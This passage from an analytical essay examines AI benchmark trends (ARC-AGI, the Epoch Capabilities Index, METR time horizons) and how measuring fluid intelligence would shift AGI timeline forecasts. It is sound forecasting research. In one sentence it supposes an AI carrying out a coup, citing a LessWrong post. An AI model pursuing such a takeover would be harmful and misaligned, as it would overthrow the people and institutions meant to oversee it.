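The steps also depend on which models are included. Anthropic's Fable-class models reached about 20%, and Fable 5 came out a month before Sol. If that score counts as the record for June, the first step grows to about 3.9 in log-odds and Sol drops out of the series.

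Wasted actions lower the score, so it isn't the share of games solved, and its log-odds aren't the odds of solving a game or level. If both models finished every level, using 31% fewer actions would explain Astra's entire gain over Opus 5. The gain could also come from completing many more levels, which would be a different kind of progress.

The table has no scores for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Hydrogen or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models*, in the car-repair magazine FenderBender, listed them among the leading general models in November 2026.

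### A jump measured in years

A gain of 30 points means little unless we know how fast the score was rising before. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, converts each gain into years of earlier progress. In AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the calculation is

discontinuity = (new record − old record) / past rate − years since the old record.

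The past rate is the average yearly rise over an earlier period that the researcher chooses. In AI Impacts' example, a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the past rate, and subtracting the five years that have passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. Because of this subtraction, a breakthrough that only returns a stalled series to its old trend doesn't count as a discontinuity.

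AI Impacts also has a rule for deciding when a faster trend has begun. One surprising data point doesn't change the past rate much, but after two in a row, the researcher starts a new trend at the third point.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals, and calls one moderate at 10 years and large at 100. It covers 38 trends, most of them chosen because they looked likely to contain a discontinuity. Twenty had one of at least 10 years, and ten events produced a clear one of more than 100 years. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive. Neither of the AI cases, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018 and AlexNet, reached 10 years. AlexNet is the neural network that won an image-recognition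 contest in 2012 and helped start the deep learning boom, but AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

A jump can also come with a change in the rate of growth. A superconductor discovered in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum operating temperature. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview either comes close to a moderate discontinuity or passes it, depending on whether o1 is counted in the earlier trend. Language models had gone from 0% in 2020 to about 30% with o1, or about 7 points a year. At that rate, the 75.7% that o3 reached in its lower-compute setting was six or seven years ahead of the trend. But o1 came out only weeks before o3, and without it the past rate falls to about 4 points a year and the jump grows to 13 years. Programs built for ARC Prize's competition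 had by then reached about 55% on a different hidden set, so the jump would be much smaller if the record included every kind of program.

The same calculation can test a claim about GPT-6 Astra. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calling the model "a meaningful step change in frontier-model performance". Projecting forward the average rate of growth from late March to Opus 5 on 24 July, Astra's 62.7% arrived about three months early if growth is measured in percentage points, but about five days late if it is measured in log-odds. Two earlier points are very few for a trend, but the results show that whether a score looks like a step change can depend entirely on the scale.

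### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark can track growth only until models reach its maximum score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks of different difficulty. It applies the formula of item response theory to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, giving each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. Epoch AI estimates all these values together from the available scores. Models evaluated on some of the same benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so the index can place an early model and a recent one on the same scale even if they share no benchmark. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results for each model.

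Epoch scores models on an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130, GPT-5 fixed at 150, and all other models placed relative to those two. A rise of 14 points a year is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other rises, such as 6 points a year in another period. Old scores shift slightly whenever Epoch adds data and refits the curves. When Epoch launched the index, it found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

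In the table that Epoch AI published with data to 1 September 2026, the record stood at 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 and 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored 135.8, and the smaller o1-mini, which scored 136.6. The record had risen by 6.6 points in 84 days. AI Impacts' method gives three answers, depending on the past rate:

| Past rate | Points a year | Years of progress in 6.6 points | Discontinuity |
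|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 years |
| Epoch's trend for models without reasoning | 6 | 1.1 | 0.9 years |
| Epoch's earlier fit, up to April 2024 | 8.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 years |

The first rate is low because GPT-4 was well ahead of its time and the frontier advanced little for over a year afterwards. The rate is also very uncertain, because Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If GPT-4's score were at the bottom of that range, the past rate would be about 7 points a year. At the top, the rate would be slightly negative and the method would give no answer. The longer trends are more reliable, and they put the jump at seven to eleven months.

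A jump of nine months' progress is far below AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity, which is ten years of progress at the previous rate in a single step. But that threshold suits ships and explosives better than a series that covers only three and a half years. Even at the slow rate of 3 points a year, a single release would have had to raise the index from 130 to about 160, a level it did not reach until April 2026. A nine-month jump could still matter a great deal to someone who had planned safety work around the old trend.

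o1 set the next record, 142.7, in December 2024. Together the two releases raised the index by 12.7 points in six months, after a rise of 3.8 points in the fifteen months before. No release since has stood out as much. Epoch puts GPT-6 Astra at 167, about 4.5 points above the previous record, held by Claude Fable 5. The trend line that Epoch fitted before Astra's release predicted 165.3 for that date, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. At 14 points a year, Astra was about a month ahead of the trend. Its score was within the range expected on this index, although the model looked like a break in the other series.

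### The faster trend since 2024

Epoch AI has analysed the acceleration in several ways, with different results because it fitted different curves. One study fitted two connected straight lines to the frontier from December 2021 to December 2025, and the best fit joined them at 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.3 to 3.1. The two lines outperformed a single line in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. This is decent evidence of an acceleration, although it comes from only 17 record-setting models and Epoch did not compare the two lines with smooth exponential growth.

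The April date is hard to attribute to reasoning models because it falls five months before the release of o1-preview. Even the end of the 90% interval, 19 August 2024, is before that release. The estimate may be early because the fitted lines are required to meet. If the record jumped in September, a continuous line could reach the higher level only by starting to rise earlier. This kind of fit can detect a change in slope, but it can't show a jump separately from the slope.

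Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) dropped that requirement. It compared eight shapes of growth, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each shape to the earlier data and checked how well it predicted later results, mainly over the next six months. It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a test in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

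On the first three measures, separate lines for models with and without reasoning predicted best, showing a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for a clean break is weaker than the evidence for acceleration. On WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch suggests this may be because WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, which is not what companies have been training them for. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break.

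The agreement between the other three is weaker evidence than it seems, because all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The trends on such closely related tests would change at the same time even if companies had only found a better way to train for them.

### METR's time horizons

METR's measure covers the longest period, starting with GPT-2 in 2019. Its testers record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then see which ones a model can do. They fit a curve of the form

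chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the human time for the task and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR estimates the horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 3.5 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In January 2026 METR calculated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with every 196 days over the whole series. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so the recent doubling time is probably somewhat longer than 89 days. The ECI also suggests that growth has sped up. If each doubling corresponds to 5 points, a rise of 14 points a year implies a doubling about every four months, and a rise of 6 points a year implies one about every ten months.

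METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in spring 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A jump in the second half of 2026 could therefore have gone unmeasured.

Neither series isolates fluid reasoning. The ECI combines tests of knowledge with tests of reasoning and gives the most weight to those that are most informative about the general factor. A company that bought better training data for chemistry and programming would raise its model's score without improving the model's ability to handle unfamiliar rules. METR's horizon depends on knowing tools and programming languages and on avoiding fatal errors during long tasks, and most professionals who finish an eight-hour task do so with skills they already have.

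*ARC-AGI-3* is the better measure in principle, but it has only existed since March 2026 and practice with similar games may have inflated the scores. IQ-style tests go back a little further. Jaš and Gams report in *IQ Progression of Large Language Models* that the best scores on a private test rose from about 70 to 125 between May 2024 and September 2025, but their analysis is secondary and weakly sourced.

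### A jump, a steeper slope or more computation

In Epoch's latest trend lines, the line for reasoning models starts at 137.3 on 12 September 2024, when the line for other models is at 132.6. The 4.7-point difference equals about nine months of progress at the other models' rate. By June 2026 the reasoning line reaches 162, while the other line would reach about 144 if it continued. Roughly a quarter of that 18-point gap therefore comes from the initial jump, and the rest comes from faster growth.

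That division relies on a line nobody could observe. Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, as a reasoning model, including some that answer directly. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, so models without reasoning passed o1-mini five and a half months after its release. They were still improving when companies moved most of their effort away from them.

Pairs of closely related models in Epoch's table are more direct evidence of what reasoning adds:

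| Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference in ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024): 135.2 | Flash Thinking (January 2025): 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024): 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025): 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025): 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025): 144.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026): 143.6 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026): 158.7 | 15.1 |

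DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3, so comparing the two is close to a controlled experiment. R1 gained 6.6 points over V3, about a year of progress at the old rate, though the two were released only weeks apart. The GPT-5.5 pair is less well controlled, because the Instant version is built for quick everyday answers and may differ in other ways. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.5 Instant, the index rose by about 5 points a year, close to the old trend for models without reasoning. If the comparison is fair, models' performance with little thinking has kept improving at about the same pace, and most of the acceleration comes from what they gain by thinking. Cotton-Barratt would call that gain fluid intelligence, but psychologists might not, since a large part of it comes from practised routines in mathematics and code.

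A larger gain from thinking could just mean that models think for longer. The clearest example is the o3 preview, whose score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 75.7% to 87.5% when OpenAI used 172 times as much computation, a gain of about 1.6 points for each doubling. OpenAI never sold that version, so nobody outside the company knows its real cost, and ARC Prize's estimates have ranged from a few thousand dollars per task to about $30,000. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, scores usually level off as a model spends more time reasoning.

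GPT-5.2 Pro beat the December 2024 score a year later for $11.64 a task, and ten weeks after that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% for 52 cents a task. Extra computation explains why the high score arrived in December 2024 and not later, but it can't explain why a better score soon cost several thousand times less. Cheaper chips and lower prices account for some of the fall, and practice with the puzzles' format probably accounts for more, but models must also have become better at using each token.

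The February 2026 results on ARC-AGI-2 separate the effect of higher spending from that of newer models fairly well. Deep Think cost 14 times as much per task as Gemini 3.1 Pro and scored 7.5 points more, which is roughly the gain available from spending more on one company's models at one time. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost a sixteenth as much per task as GPT-5.2 Pro had in December and scored 23 points more. Small specialised systems were cheaper still. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the winner of that year's competition scored 24% at 20 cents a task.

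When ARC Prize tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, more thinking lowered the cost, though the cheapest run on the Standard harness still cost about $475 a game. Epoch is reluctant to name a single cause of the acceleration because reinforcement learning, longer answers and larger computing budgets all arrived within a few months of each other. Companies could help separate these possible causes by publishing each new model's score at a fixed number of tokens per question, because longer thinking couldn't explain a rise in those scores.

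## What a measurement would change in AI timelines

Suppose researchers had a test of fluid intelligence whose scores did not improve with practice on similar problems. Its results would change some people's timelines a lot and others' hardly at all, depending on what they already expect and what they think AI needs before it becomes dangerous.

### What each view predicts

The table below has two rows for the threshold view because Ruthenis expects the core of general intelligence to form some time before it causes a visible jump.

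| View | Level now | Next few releases | Effect of scale alone | Warning before dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, before the core forms | About zero | Flat | Very little | None |
| Threshold, core formed but no visible jump yet | Low* | Slow rise* | Slow rise* | Little, because the rise looks ordinary |
| Gradual | Low to moderate* | Steady rise* | Steady rise* | Several releases |
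| Substitution | Low | Little change or a slow rise | Little, though stored knowledge grows | None from this test |

The asterisks mark where the gradual view predicts the same data as the threshold view does before its visible jump. On a test that rewards practice, the first row looks the same too, because a model with no core would still gain points as its learned heuristics improved. The views differ most in the last column, which nobody can check until the dangerous capability has arrived.

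According to *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 AI experts for a March 2025 report, and 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result is compatible with every row. Someone who holds the gradual view can expect improvements other than scale to arrive in small steps, and since 2024 few new models have differed from their predecessors only in size.

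### How far one result should move someone

How far a result should shift someone's opinion depends on how much more likely it is under one view than under the other:

new odds = old odds × P(result | gradual view) / P(result | threshold view).

Take someone who starts at even odds and then sees steady gains over several releases. The probabilities here are invented for illustration.

| Test | Chance of steady gains, gradual view | Chance of steady gains, threshold view | Belief in gradual view after steady gains | Belief in gradual view without them |
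|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% | 33% |
| Leak-free | 0.7 | 0.1 | 87.5% | 25% |

Steady gains on the leaky test are fairly likely even under the threshold view, because practice alone could produce them. Observing them therefore moves the odds against that view only from 1:1 to 4:3. The odds move to 7:1 if the steady gains appear on the leak-free test, where the threshold view makes them surprising, though still possible if a weak core were slowly gaining influence.

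Seven independent results from leaky tests would be slightly stronger evidence than one result from the leak-free test, since (4/3)⁷ is about 7.5. But results from leaky tests are seldom independent. If companies train their models on one kind of puzzle, scores will rise on all the tests that use that kind.

Someone who thinks the test has an even chance of leaking would average the two rows, which gives 0.75 and 0.35, and end up at 68%. Work on a test's validity can therefore be more useful than another year of scores. Even with a leak-free test, someone who began 95% sure of the threshold view would still be 73% sure of it after seeing steady gains.

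### Why the shape of growth does not fix a date

Changing one's mind about whether fluid intelligence grows gradually or suddenly affects a timeline only if the two views imply different dates. Suppose someone thinks the chance of dangerous AI by 2030 is 50% if the gradual view is right and 40% if the threshold view is right. Evidence that raises their confidence in the gradual view from 50% to 87.5% would raise the overall chance from 45% to 49%. If the two chances were 60% and 10%, the same evidence would raise the overall chance from 35% to 54%.

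The case that a measurement would change timelines a lot comes from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a LessWrong post from June 2024. At the time, language models were bad at planning how to rearrange coloured blocks, and their scores fell almost to zero when researchers disguised the words in the problem. They also did badly on ARC puzzles. The post argues that if models can't reason generally, and neither scale nor added tools will fix this soon, then dangerous AGI is at least one significant breakthrough away, since an AI that can't plan simple tasks is unlikely to carry out a coup.

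If nothing fundamental is missing, a much faster forecast is more plausible, according to the post. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that AI might do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. A later introduction to the same series of posts, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, explains that this matters because many fast scenarios rely on language models speeding up AI research, which probably requires them to reason well in unfamiliar areas.

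An alternative explanation for the failures was that small errors add up over many steps, which scaling might fix without any new ingredient.

Commenters on the post accepted that a missing ingredient mattered but disagreed about how. One thought it would lengthen timelines, though not by enough to justify ignoring very short ones. Another thought it mainly made timelines more uncertain in both directions, because a smaller system with the ingredient might compete with the largest language models and arrive sooner than Aschenbrenner's trend lines implied. A third expected language models to search for better algorithms and find their own replacement. Someone replied that models are bad at searching in a new domain, so this disagreement also depends on their fluid intelligence.

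The second commenter's point explains how Ruthenis could expect a jump and still expect, in 2023, that AGI would arrive within ten years. Someone who believes models are missing an ingredient has to forecast when researchers will find it, and a test showing that models still lack it helps little with that forecast.

Gradual growth can also be very fast. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of task recent models can complete doubles about every 3.5 months, which is roughly tenfold growth each year. Going from 16 hours of human work to a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings. Steady growth would get there in about two years at this rate, or four at METR's older estimate of one doubling every seven months.

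Under the substitution view, a low fluid score would barely lengthen a timeline. Eli already thought that models had weak fluid intelligence and that AI could probably become dangerous without much more of it. A high score would change his view more, because it would suggest that ordinary development can produce fluid intelligence.

In a 2025 forum exchange, two people discussed whether forecasters need the distinction between fluid and crystallized intelligence. One argued that people judge an AI as they would a human with the same results, so they expect a model that passes the bar exam to be nearly ready to practise law. If its score came mostly from crystallized intelligence, it could be much further from real legal work than it appears. The other basically agreed but gave more weight to extrapolating task horizons directly. He also thought models were good at competitive programming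 largely because it is easy to train for with reinforcement learning and easy to apply more computation to, rather than because they know more.

Extrapolating the trend in time horizons makes sense while the tasks it measures resemble the tasks people care about. A forecaster who knows that models can complete two-day software projects doesn't need to know which kind of intelligence they used. A fluid score would be useful if it could predict where the trend will stop holding. Researchers could test this by comparing models with similar time horizons but different fluid scores, to see whether those with higher scores later do better in unfamiliar jobs. If they don't, the score won't improve timeline forecasts, even if it measures reasoning well.

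### How forecasters have responded to new results

o1-preview was the first model to change the mind of the person who wrote *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*. A paper reported that the model did much better on the block problems, including the disguised ones, and the post's writer called this a significant reason to think language models capable of general reasoning. But o1-preview scored only 18% on ARC-AGI-1, so someone who had chosen ARC as the deciding test would have seen little reason to change their mind that autumn.

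The post also gave probabilities, which makes it easier to judge than most of the debate. Its author gave a 10% chance that language models on their own would solve 85% of the ARC puzzles before systems that combined them with other programs did. Six months later, the o3 preview scored 87.5%. The forecast did not specify whether a reasoning model that uses an enormous amount of computation still counts as a language model on its own, so it is unclear whether this result qualifies.

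François Chollet has revised his views on AI several times. In mid-2024 he held that language models could not solve new problems and would never do the work of AI researchers, however large they became. That December he called o3's result a "surprising and important step-function increase" and wrote that everyone would have to update their intuitions about AI (reproduced in Willison, 2024). In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

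The last of these changes is the most informative, because Chollet had said beforehand what would count as progress. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that when top models were still scoring below 1%, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI. ARC Prize had also expected that even an AI able to solve the games might need many more actions than a person, but found a more "binary-like pattern", in which leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

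This pattern gives only limited support to the threshold view, because a model may understand each game suddenly while the number of games it understands rises gradually. But the pattern does affect how to read the scores. If models seldom play inefficiently once they understand a game, a middling score probably means they completed some levels efficiently and failed to complete others.

Other people drew different conclusions from the same test. In July 2026 the blogger Alberto noted, half mockingly, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that if the line on the chart continued, ARC-AGI-3 would be solved at the end of the year. Astra reached 99.9% on one harness in September, so even that date was too late if the harness counts. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepted that the model seemed to be an advance, and felt vindicated because Astra built symbolic models of the games, an approach he had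 long recommended. He denied that it was proof of AGI and said the key question was how robust the ability was. He expected many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

Marcus's reaction shows how a model's success can leave a sceptic's general view intact. If a critic says that language models need a symbolic component, and a model then writes its own symbolic rules, the critic can say that the model now has the missing component. Someone who holds the gradual view can call the same behaviour one more skill learned in training. To settle the disagreement, the two would have to agree beforehand whether a model that invents its own notation counts as a language model or as something new.

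Lukas Donkers, a developer of ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't show that AGI had arrived, but that people could be very confident it hadn't while the test remained unsolved. A perfect score wouldn't prove that a system is AGI, but if failure is strong evidence against AGI, success must be at least some evidence for it. Suppose the chance that a system is AGI is 10%, that any AGI would solve the games, and that half of all other systems would too. A success then raises the chance to 18%.

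Low scores can mislead forecasters too. In April 2025, someone in another forum debate predicted that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent at the start of 2030, partly because leading models scored below 5% on ARC-AGI-2. One commenter answered that the designers had picked the puzzles because models failed them, so early failure was weak evidence. Another suggested that models might suddenly grasp such puzzles within a generation or two. Ten months later, Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 85%. The prediction may still be right, but low scores on ARC-AGI-2 no longer support it.

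### Forecasts that rely on other evidence

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts four times between December 2025 and November 2026, mainly in response to evidence about coding and research. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates coding in 2027. The December update moved the dates back. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* quotes the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying things seemed to be going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario.

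By April, Kokotajlo had moved the other way. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), his median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The main reasons for the change were METR's new time horizons, which suggested a doubling time of about four months, and Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need (at 80% reliability) from three years of human work to one.

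In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that time horizons had serious weaknesses for this purpose. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers work with AI. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

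months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20, which gives a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. Anthropic employees had reported an average uplift of 4. With that figure and a doubling time of 3.5 months, the wait is nine months. The top of the range in a METR study, which METR thought was biased downward, was an uplift of 1.2. With that figure and a doubling time of 5 months, the wait is almost three years.

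All three measures gave similar dates, but the three forecasters, who gave them different weights and made other judgements of their own, did not. These were their forecasts for an Automated Coder if companies go as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
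| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agree on the earliest plausible date and differ by 40 years on the latest. One would expect this if they agreed about the current trend but disagreed about how likely it is to stall, for instance because an ingredient is missing. A leak-free test of fluid intelligence could do most to narrow the disagreement about stalling.

The largest change came on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published quickly and warned might contain modelling errors. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had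 given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. That is the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo previously gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks by the end of 2027.

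METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end of that range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, so the revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. One of the group's simple methods also extends the recent trend in "research taste" (roughly, the skill of choosing which experiments to run) in a straight line to the end of 2027. TsviBT would object that this is the part of research most likely to need fluid intelligence, and that past progress on the other parts doesn't show that progress will continue. That objection would be much weaker if models did well on problems unlike anything in their training.

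### What the parties could agree on in advance

People on both sides can explain almost any result after they have seen it. When the author of *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* proposed an experiment with invented domains, one aim was for both sides to agree beforehand that it would provide good evidence. Such an agreement would have to cover at least these points:

- The items. People outside the AI companies should write them after a model's training has ended, in several formats unlike those of existing tests. Some could ask for discoveries that developers had kept out of the training data. Each side should be able to reject an item before any model attempts it.
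- The harness. The agreement should name the one that decides the result. Astra's two scores would let both sides claim to have been right. A reasonable choice would give a model the memory its ordinary customers get, but no tools that the human test-takers lacked.
- The budget. Fixed limits on money, tokens and attempts for each item would stop a company from producing a jump by spending a hundred times as much, as OpenAI did with the o3 preview.
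- The scale. The parties could choose log-odds or percentage points. Alternatively, they could adopt the rule that Epoch AI used to compare growth curves, and favour whichever curve best predicts results it was not fitted to.
- The size of jump that would count. One possible standard is a gain worth three years of earlier progress, in a single release, on at least three tests that have little in common. The parties should also say how many releases without such a gain would count against the threshold view.

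They would also need to write down how likely each outcome is if their view is right, since an update can't be calculated without those probabilities. This would be hardest for Ruthenis, who would have to name a score that would surprise him even though his view is compatible with both high scores and slow improvement.
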